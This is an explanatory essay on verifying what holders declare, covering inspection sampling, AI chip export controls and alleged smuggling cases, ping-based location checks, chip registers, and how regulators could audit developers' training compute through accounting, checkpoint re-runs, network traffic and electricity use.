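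Holders often complain that surprise visits disrupt work or happen when the person with the keys is away. Giving short notice can solve this, as long as the notice is shorter than the time needed to bring in substitutes for missing items. A few hours may be too long for rifles if another depot is nearby. A day may be safe for a hospital irradiator that takes a week to move. The regulator should freeze the records and stop shipments when it gives notice. It can also require each site to name a deputy who can open every store.

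### Too few inspectors

Regulators rarely have enough staff to visit every site often, so they tend to concentrate on places that are cheap to reach. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models random, costly inspections and includes a case in which the people most expensive to inspect may not be monitored at all. That may be efficient if the cost of inspecting them is fixed, but a dishonest holder could move its stock to a remote site to avoid inspection. Every site should therefore have some chance of a visit.

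Suppose a regulator has 1,000 sites and can make 100 visits a year. It could make 60 visits to the 200 riskiest sites and 40 to the other 800, so that each risky site has a 30% chance of a visit and each of the others has a 5% chance. If a visit always reveals a lie, deterring a $5 million fraud requires a penalty of more than about $17 million at the risky sites and more than $100 million elsewhere. If the law caps penalties at $50 million, the regulator needs to visit more than 10% of the other 800 sites. Including the 60 visits to the riskiest sites, it would have to make over 140 visits a year, or find a sanction that costs holders more than the fine.

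## Applying the checks to AI chips

Most of the checks described so far can work on AI chips, and some should work better than they do on rifles. A few companies design nearly all the advanced chips, each chip has a unique ID number, and the newest ones can reply to a message from abroad with a signature that is hard to forge. But each chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars, and the United States has restricted exports of the best ones to China since 2022. Someone who diverts chips can make far more money than someone who takes home an office laptop, so a regulator has to plan for deceit.

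### What companies report now

American export law makes the seller responsible for most of the reporting. A company that wants to send advanced chips to a restricted destination must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A new rule widened this duty on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates as added destinations, with exceptions for some buyers.

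Sellers also need a licence, wherever the buyer is, if they know the chips are going to a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. They must get information from the data centre about how it checks its customers, including whether anyone in those countries owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knew.

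This presumption is sensible, because otherwise a seller could stay within the law by not asking. But it doesn't ensure that the answers are true. The data centre describes its own customers to a company that wants to sell it chips, and the seller's declaration to BIS is based on that description.

According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, BIS once had one type of approval for some foreign data centres that depended on the applicant's ability to verify that its chips had stayed in the intended country. The November rule removed the approval scheme for data centres along with the rest of the previous administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

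Export licences are a poor guide to who holds chips. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. A register that counted approvals as holdings would have listed chips those buyers did not have.

BIS staff also make end-use checks, which the department calls post-shipment verifications. They visit after delivery to confirm that exported goods are with the approved user. At a congressional hearing described in *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push*, a congresswoman said that only 11 officers were doing such checks overseas. If each made two visits a week for 46 weeks a year, they would make about 1,000 visits a year to cover every kind of controlled goods.

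American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in selected shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This gives them evidence that holders don't control. A tracker can reveal a detour between the factory and the buyer, but it follows the packaging or server it is hidden in, so it may stop being useful when someone repacks the goods.

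### What Nvidia's software can show

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free and already monitors more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip), according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites.

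The data centre's operator installs a small program on its servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the program reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program also provides attestation, a statement about the device or its software signed with a cryptographic key held in the device. Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from how long messages take to travel between the chip and Nvidia's servers, according to an Nvidia official in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

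If the operator is honest, this is a much better inventory than a spreadsheet. The program detects when a GPU fails or someone moves it to another server, and nobody has to retype serial numbers.

A dishonest operator can leave the program off the diverted chips. Suppose a company buys 10,000 GPUs, sells 3,000 of them to a smuggler and installs the program on the other 7,000. All 7,000 will accurately report that they are genuine and in Malaysia. To discover that 3,000 are missing, someone must compare the program's data with a list of the 10,000 chips the company received.

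Nvidia has not explained how this comparison will work. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* quotes TechCrunch as reporting that the software does not provide data directly to Nvidia and can't identify smuggled stock by itself. That seems to conflict with TecnoAndroid's description of a service run by Nvidia. Both could be right if the data are stored in the customer's own account and Nvidia's staff don't look at them. In that case, the customer would present its own records to BIS during an audit, and BIS should ask for the supplier's sales list before accepting them.

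Nvidia's announcement also gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for neoclouds that refuse. The obvious sanction would be to stop selling to them. That could work against a company that needs new chips every year, but much less well against one set up to make a single large purchase.

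### Replica servers in a warehouse

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China (department release, described in Gerut 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

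The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replica servers to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors. The release also describes security-camera footage of people loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the replicas. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which draws on the indictment, they did this to prepare for a Commerce Department check in December 2025.

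No court had ruled on these allegations as of April 2026. Two of the defendants had been under arrest since March, and the third was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the individuals deceived the company.

If the allegations are true, reading labels would have been useless however many the auditors read, because a label check almost never detects a replica with a genuine sticker. Switching on a few servers would have been far more effective. If half the servers in a warehouse are replicas, five chosen at random will include at least one replica about 97% of the time. If a tenth are replicas, auditors would need to test about 29 servers for a 95% chance of finding one.

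The inspector has to choose the servers, and should read the identity numbers from the chips electronically instead of from the casing. This takes planning, because a warehouse may not have suitable power or cooling. One solution is to set up a single powered bench and bring the chosen servers to it one at a time.

Prosecutors also say that one defendant managed the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-centre space. A friendly auditor would have been harder to arrange if the regulator had assigned the auditor, as in Gujarat. The regulator could also have asked the landlord and the electricity company about the space. Shorter notice might not have helped much, because the replicas were allegedly already in the warehouse.

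Even a thorough inspection shows only what was present on the day of the visit. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* mentions cases in which companies removed the GPUs from servers after an inspection. An inspector who returned and read only the server's serial number would miss the removal, so the register should also list the chips inside each server.

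### Counting Megaspeed's chips

The Singapore-based company Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within three years. In December 2025 Bloomberg compared its imports with what Nvidia's staff had seen on visits to Megaspeed's data centres. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of that report, says that customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia showed at least 136,000 imported GPUs, worth $4.6 billion. More than half, or at least 68,000, were Blackwells. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand on their visits.

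If the visitors saw 5,000 Blackwells, for example, at least 63,000 more had to be elsewhere. Nvidia replied that it had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. This is plausible, because a company can easily receive chips faster than it can build data centres. However, most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier, and Nvidia declined to say whether the number in the warehouses matched the number unaccounted for.

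Nvidia's public statements also became a little weaker. In mid-November 2025 it said that the GPUs were where they were supposed to be, and a month later it said that it had identified "substantially" all of the products. The difference between "all" and "substantially all" could be large, since even 5% of 68,000 Blackwells would be 3,400.

Counting the Blackwells in the warehouses by serial number would establish where they were that day. Someone other than Nvidia or Megaspeed should do it, using the server makers' shipping lists, on the same day as a count in the data centres so that nobody can show the same chips twice. The inspectors could check 300 serial numbers drawn at random from the lists instead of all 68,000. If they found every chip in the sample, working and genuine, then probably fewer than about 1% of the total, or 680 chips, would be missing.

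The customs figure needs checking too, because customs records can count a shipment twice and may not show that goods later left the country legally. Nvidia's sales records would help. *Why has US put Nvidia-linked Megaspeed on trade blacklist?* (Raj) reports that Commerce officials asked for them in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list a month later, but the customs records list another batch of Blackwells arriving around November 2025. If both reports are right, Megaspeed was still receiving chips five months after the ban, perhaps from server makers that had already taken its orders. A supplier's ban is therefore weak protection if its distributors hold stock.

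On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, so they need a licence to buy American technology. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation but had not charged the company by late November, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*.

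Reuters has since reported that a former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). That is more than the value of all the imports Bloomberg found, so the two figures can't cover the same set of purchases, and neither confirms the other.

Megaspeed's reported imports alone exceed the roughly 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covered in November 2026. The software would also have been little help with boxed chips, and Nvidia said many of Megaspeed's chips were in boxes.

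### How many chips go missing

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China, and the published estimates use different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. *Chip Smuggling* (2026) gives the research institute Epoch AI's estimate of between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents" by the end of 2025. An H100 is an older Nvidia chip, and a newer chip counts as more than one because it can do more work. The second estimate therefore measures computing capacity, so subtracting one figure from the other would not give a meaningful result.

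The range is wide because investigators don't know how much smuggling they miss. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher Tavenner interviewed, says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% is hidden. If the known cases added up to 100,000 chips, the true total would be 200,000 with 50% hidden and a million with 90% hidden.

The hidden share also affects whether penalties deter smugglers. At the congressional hearing, the head of export enforcement suggested that penalties could start at four times the value of the illegal sale. If half of all smuggling is detected and everyone caught pays, the expected penalty is twice the value of the sale, which would deter almost anyone. If only a tenth is detected, the expected penalty is 40% of the sale's value, and a smuggler who expects to make more than that will still go ahead.

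Public records give a minimum count. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. She also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These counts are much smaller than the other estimates, and Kondi writes that they almost certainly understate the problem because they include only chips named in a document. They are still useful because each recorded purchase or shipment identifies a buyer or route to investigate.

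Import totals can also help inspectors decide where to look. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, says that Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia were among the eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Some of those chips must be for genuine data centres, which countries compete to attract, so the totals are a good reason to inspect more in these countries but not evidence against any one buyer.

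### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification establishes where a chip is by technical or physical means, without relying on its holder's word. The main remote method, ping-based location verification, uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number to sign, as in the identity check for devices with a built-in key, and measures how long the reply takes.

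Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. In general, the greatest possible distance in kilometres is 100 times the round trip in milliseconds.

The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables don't run in straight lines and the network and signing take time. Every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit, so the trusted server should repeat the measurement many times and use the shortest result.

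A quick answer is strong evidence of where a chip is, but a slow one proves very little. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a server in Singapore over fibre in less than about 38 milliseconds. An answer in 2 milliseconds would put the chip within 200 km of Singapore and rule out China. An answer in 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one in Singapore on a congested network.

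Checking a chip's location by response delay is harder to cheat than satellite positioning, where a holder can feed the receiver a false signal. A holder can easily slow an answer down, but this makes the chip seem further away, and a smuggler needs it to seem closer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes delay as much less precise than GPS but precise enough for export controls.

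This protection has limits. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light does through fibre, so if a holder built a fast enough radio link, a 10-millisecond answer could come from up to 1,500 km away. Nearby borders are a bigger problem in practice. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 2-millisecond answer to a server in Hanoi would not rule out a chip just across the border. Adding servers in other directions helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. Voltgrid News puts the best accuracy at about 20 miles, citing CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That corresponds to about a third of a millisecond.

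The weakest point is the key, because a smuggler who copied it out of the chip could put it in an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then answer on the chip's behalf and avoid the delay of forwarding the message to China and back. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which would be harder to copy than a stored number. The method recognised up to 100% of GPUs in small tests, which is promising. But even if a test identified 100 out of 100 chips correctly, the error rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 chips in a register of a million. Someone would also have to record each chip's fingerprint before it left the supplier.

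### CSET's comparison of five methods

In October 2026, CSET published a study by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen on ways to verify the location of exported chips. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they looked at five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections of chips that the holder mails in, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, ping-based checks and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

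The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. All the other methods, including inventory tools, fell short on security. An inventory tool runs on the holder's own computers and reports on the chips the holder connects to it, so the holder, who has the most to hide, controls the source of the data.

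Fleet Intelligence is an inventory tool that can also measure signal delay, so it doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify location during audits. A regulator should give much more weight to a signed answer timed by a server that the holder doesn't control than to a list of GPUs on the operator's screen.

CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two acceptable methods. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario.

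The simulation's result is plausible because remote checks cost so much less than inspections. IAPS estimated that a software system based on signal delay would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At an assumed $10,000 per visit, $1 million would pay for only 100 inspections. But a simulation can't establish how many smugglers would learn to copy keys, and running many scenarios doesn't help if they all leave out the same trick. CSET recommends adding a small number of physical inspections to a ping-based system. If inspectors chose chips at random from those that had passed the remote check, the regulator could also use the visits to estimate that check's error rate.

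### Chips that are switched off

A ping-based check can't locate a chip that has no power or network connection. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that such checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse before installation. This gap is serious because diversion in the replica case allegedly took place at this stage.

A regulator can reduce the gap by inspecting chips that don't respond. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips are in China and never respond. Of the 98,000 chips in the right place, 5% (4,900) are off at any time because they are being repaired or are still in boxes. The regulator then has 6,900 unresponsive chips, 29% of which are diverted. An inspector who asks to see one of them is over 14 times as likely to find it gone as one who picks a chip from the whole list.

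Waiting narrows the list further, because most honest owners want to use expensive chips quickly and few of their chips should still be silent after six months. The regulator could require buyers to switch on each chip within a fixed period after delivery or pay for an inspection of any still in storage. Some delays will be genuine, such as those caused by a late power connection, and an inspection would let honest owners prove it.

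No single method covers a chip's whole life.

| Method | In transit | In a warehouse | In use | How a holder could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tracker | Yes | Sometimes | No | Repack the goods |
| Reading labels on a visit | No | Yes | Yes | Move labels to replicas |
| Switching on random servers on a visit | No | Yes, with a power supply | Yes | Move the chips after the visit |
| Operator-installed inventory software | No | No | Yes | Leave it off diverted chips |
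| Signal delay | No | No | Yes | Copy the key, or keep the chip offline |
| Supplier's sales list against chips seen | Shows what left the supplier | Yes | Yes | Hide a resale behind a false buyer |

Avellar suggests using delay checks first, then a video or on-site inspection when something looks wrong. She warns that a holder could fake a video feed with AI. A video tour of a warehouse full of silent chips would have much the same weakness as reading labels, so an inspector should go in person.

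### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of location check compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical ones such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. The department would choose among them and have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

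Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, quotes people saying that congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs had agreed by 4 December 2026 to put the bill into the annual defence package. The final text was not yet public, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the bill had a good chance of becoming law.

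Eastland describes the requirement as a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism. If the department accepted inventory software alone, a company could comply with a method that CSET found insecure. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, points out that the word "periodic" would allow predictable visits. The department could fix both problems in its regulations by requiring signed answers to servers outside the holder's control and by choosing inspection dates at random.

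Companies would do most of the monitoring. The bill would require chipmakers to track their chips and tell the government if they suspect any have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location data would stay with the companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This protects customers' privacy, but it lets the supplier decide what is credible when the suspect is its own customer. In the Megaspeed case, federal investigators were still looking when Nvidia said publicly that it had found no evidence of diversion. A regulator should at least be able to draw a random sample of the supplier's data and repeat the analysis.

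Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that the bill was not a viable solution and could do more harm than good. But according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised by Newsroom America, Nvidia privately told the congressman behind the proposal that its tracking requirements were technically doable. Nvidia has also made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which weakens the claim that chips can't report their location at all.

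The stronger version of the objection is that software that works on 100,000 GPUs belonging to cooperative customers may be less reliable against people trying to defeat it, which few have yet done. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* accepts that the method may never be fully secure but considers it useful as an early warning. That seems right, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof that a holder is honest.

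Tracking features also have commercial drawbacks. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether they could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies, and buyers elsewhere may have similar worries. A sales executive at one of Nvidia's partners told Martin that honest customers in Malaysia already faced a new layer of compliance, but he was willing to promise to use the software if it helped them get approval.

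### What a chip register should record

Location checks would be more useful if the regulator had a list of all the chips that should respond. IAPS recommends combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry for this reason. The supplier should make the first entry, so the list doesn't depend on buyers' declarations.

Each entry should identify the chip and its server, and record whether the chip is in transit, in storage, in use or retired. It should also give the dates of the last signed answer and the last visit by someone independent of the holder. These are different kinds of evidence, and a single "last verified" date would not show which one the regulator has.

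Resale is the hardest part to record. As Feldgoise explains, a chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the user, which makes four transfers. If companies correctly report 98% of transfers, only about 92% of chips will have a complete history. In a register of a million chips, carelessness alone would leave about 78,000 with incomplete histories. Requiring both parties to report each transfer, as the American register of radioactive sources does, would reveal many of these gaps within days.

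Ownership records are still useful when location checks fail. After reports that servers with Blackwell chips had turned up in Shanghai, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. A complete record of transfers would show investigators who had the servers after that customer, or that the customer was the last to report having them.

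Repair requests could provide a second list. Nvidia says it does not service diverted systems, so a smuggler has to find another repairer or get someone in an approved country to send in the broken chip. If a GPU arrives for repair from a company that has never appeared in the chip's record, the regulator knows which chip and which company to ask about.

BIS doesn't have enough staff to follow up every lead in a register of this size. Avellar describes a proposal for BIS to accredit private auditors, though no such system exists yet. If BIS adopts it, the safeguards from the Gujarat trial should apply to these auditors too. In a chip warehouse, a repeat inspection could be as simple as switching on ten of the same servers a week later and checking that the same chips respond.

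## Applying the checks to computing use and model weights

An inspector can count chips, but a regulator often needs to know what their owners used them for. Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations but leaves behind no physical object, only a file of the model's weights (the numbers it learned), which people can copy like any other file. Existing laws rely almost entirely on what developers report about their computing use and model weights.

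### What developers must report

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or expecting to reach it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* adds that the notice must include the estimated total and how the developer calculated it.

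Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) describe two methods for estimating the computing used to train a model. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the training time. The architecture-based method calculates the number of operations from the model's design. A common approximation is six operations per weight for each token (a fragment of text) in the training data, so training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10^25 operations.

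A developer's estimate of its training compute can be off by up to 30%, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). If the true total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate 30% too low is 0.98 × 10^25. That is below the 10^25 reporting threshold, so the developer could honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

California, New York and Illinois set their threshold ten times higher, and their laws say much more about safety than about computing.

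| Law | Threshold | What large developers file | Required outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Notice with the computing estimate and method | None routinely, though the Commission can investigate |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety framework, model reports, summaries of risks from internal use, incidents within 15 days | No yearly audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10^26 | Ownership and contact details, incidents within 72 hours | No yearly audit |
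| Illinois's SB 315 | 10^26 | Much the same as California, plus ownership details and incidents within 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 |

None of the three states seems to require a developer to file its computing total, even though that total decides whether the law applies. A developer that underestimates it may file nothing, and the state would then have no form to check. California's legislators anticipated this problem. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and aim for definitions that outsiders can verify.

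Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the version the governor signed, requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties to follow a safety framework and publish reports. Those duties don't include a computing total, so the auditor need not recalculate one. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment can't depend on the result.

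The same text caps civil penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for 90 days costs about $43 million, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter a company that can afford such a run.

### Two American rules that no longer apply

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the US Commerce Department to make companies report the location and total computing power of very large computing clusters. The initial threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15. Developers of the most powerful models also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

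That same month, the Commerce Department added an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, as GAO's *B-337935* records. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the control excluded models whose weights anyone can download and closed models below 10^26 operations. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the rule that replaced it in November 2026 says the old framework "has never been enforced". Holland & Knight confirm that the new rule removed the control on weights. The episode is therefore no evidence of how well such a control would have worked.

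The November rule restricts the use of chips by limiting how much computing a data centre can rent to companies from China and certain other countries before sellers need a licence. The limit is about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, 750 chips perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold.

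The restriction can also apply to chips a data centre already has, if it later changes what it uses them for (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A visit to count the chips would not reveal such a change, because they would still be in the same racks.

### Accounting for a cluster's operations

A data centre can keep accounts of its chips' time, much as a nuclear plant keeps a balance of its plutonium. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this compute accounting. The operator records what its chips did, someone else checks the records, and the operator then tries to show that too little unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited training run.

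Suppose that a cluster has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and that they run at 40% of full speed for 90 days (7.776 million seconds). The cluster then performs

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

If the developer has declared training runs that total 2.0 × 10^25, another 1.1 × 10^25 is unexplained, which is enough to train an undeclared model above the EU's threshold.

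The 40% is the utilisation, the chips' average speed as a share of their maximum. The answer depends heavily on this figure, which nobody can read off the chips during a visit.

| Utilisation | Operations in 90 days | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 × 10^25 | None |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 0.3 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |

A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to claim low utilisation, and a claim of about 26% would close the gap. A low figure can also be accurate, because chips fail, wait for data or sit idle between jobs.

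An inspector can test the claim by asking when the declared runs started and finished. At 40% utilisation, they would have kept the whole cluster busy for 58 days, while at 26% they would have taken all 90. The inspector can also time a small piece of the declared work on similar chips. If it runs at 40% there, the developer has to explain why the declared runs reached only 26%. But the developer could hand over deliberately slow code, and Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation as an unsolved research problem.

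The rules also have to define an operation. Many chips can do about twice as many calculations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same cluster could perform 6.2 × 10^25 operations at the same utilisation. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations" without specifying their precision. As with the radioactive sources, two people could disagree by a factor of two without either making a mistake.

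Chips also sometimes repeat calculations to save memory. If these repeats add a third to the work, the chips perform about 2.7 × 10^25 operations in a run that the developer estimates at 2.0 × 10^25 from the model's architecture. The unexplained amount then falls from 1.1 × 10^25 to about 0.4 × 10^25. A developer should state whether its figure includes these repeats.

Much of the remaining time may have gone on answering customers' questions, failed experiments or repairs. These uses are easier to account for in chip-hours than in operations. The cluster has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At 40% utilisation, the declared runs use 13.9 million of them, which leaves 7.7 million. A hidden run of 10^25 operations would need 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or 5.6 million at 50%. To rule out such a run, the operator must prove what the chips were doing for at least 2.1 million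 of the remaining 7.7 million chip-hours.

If a developer rents its chips, an authority can compare the developer's declaration with the cloud company's invoices, which show how many chip-hours were sold. The cloud company had a commercial reason to count them correctly. This check doesn't work for a developer that owns its chips, and it is weaker if the cloud company has invested in the developer.

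Small gaps also need to be added up across sites. If 20 clusters of this size each leave 5% unexplained, each gap looks small, but the total is 3.1 × 10^25 operations. Because small violations of different kinds can combine, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each check than for the rule as a whole, for example half.

### Re-running samples of the work

A developer could make its accounts balance by exaggerating its declared runs. If it claimed 3.1 × 10^25 operations for training that took 2.0 × 10^25, the other 1.1 × 10^25 would not show up as unexplained use. Re-running samples of the declared training can reveal the exaggeration.

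During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and records which data the model saw between them. The inspector picks an interval at random, loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the declared training and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The results may differ slightly because computers round numbers, so the inspector has to decide in advance how large a difference to accept.

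The sampling formula for items in a store also works for intervals of training. If a run has 1,000 intervals and 50 are false, 57 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false interval. But those checks require rerunning 5.7% of the training, which would take 500 chips about 66 days at 40% utilisation. If the run is instead divided into 10,000 shorter intervals, with the same 5% false, 59 checks are enough and would take the same chips about a week. The drawback is that 10,000 checkpoints of a terabyte each need 10,000 terabytes of storage.

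A successful re-run is good evidence that the sampled work took place as declared, but not about other work on the same chips. The developer may also be able to write code or choose data that passes the test without matching the real run, and tests to detect this are still under development.

The checks have to run somewhere that neither side can tamper with, because the inspector won't trust the developer's machines and the developer won't send its weights to the inspector's office. Scher and Thiergart call a data centre trusted by both sides "a tall order" when the two sides are rival states. A national regulator may find this easier, because it could rent a room at the developer's site and lock its own computers inside.

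### Network traffic and electricity

Chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out mostly text. An operator's own network logs can help find honest mistakes, but an operator that hides a training run can also edit the logs. A network tap is better evidence if both sides have vetted the device and nobody can alter it unnoticed.

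Another option is to restrict the traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to everything else. At 40% utilisation, one such group would need about six years to perform 10^25 operations, so a large run would have to combine many groups.

The slow link makes that difficult. If a model has a trillion weights, each group might have to send about 2 terabytes of corrections after every training step, which takes about 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit a second. The transfers for a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years. But if a new method let the groups exchange corrections only once every 500 steps, the transfers would take 37 days, so the authority would have to lower the limit as training methods improve. Inspectors need physical access to set up the restriction, but they don't need to see any code.

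Electricity is easier to measure. If a busy chip and its share of the cooling use 1.2 kilowatts, and an idle one uses 0.4, the cluster of 10,000 chips uses about 25,900 megawatt-hours in 90 days of constant work. If the chips were busy only 64% of the time, as the declared runs would imply at 40% utilisation, the cluster would use about 19,800 megawatt-hours, a difference large enough to show up on the grid operator's bill.

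The electricity bill can contradict a claim that chips were idle, but it can't show what they were computing. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to classify work by power use if a government is trying to disguise it. They think temporary access to the code could help, because inspectors could then record the power use of known kinds of work.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers, each of which could verify compliance without the others if fully built.

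| Layer | How it would work | How ready it was in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed traces of its own work | Early versions existed but were probably hackable |
| Network taps | Vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declared work | Taps and analysis methods needed development |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total use, and trusted computers re-run samples | Several technical problems were unsolved |
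| Whistleblower programmes | Staff privately report violations | Ready to set up, with uncertain results |
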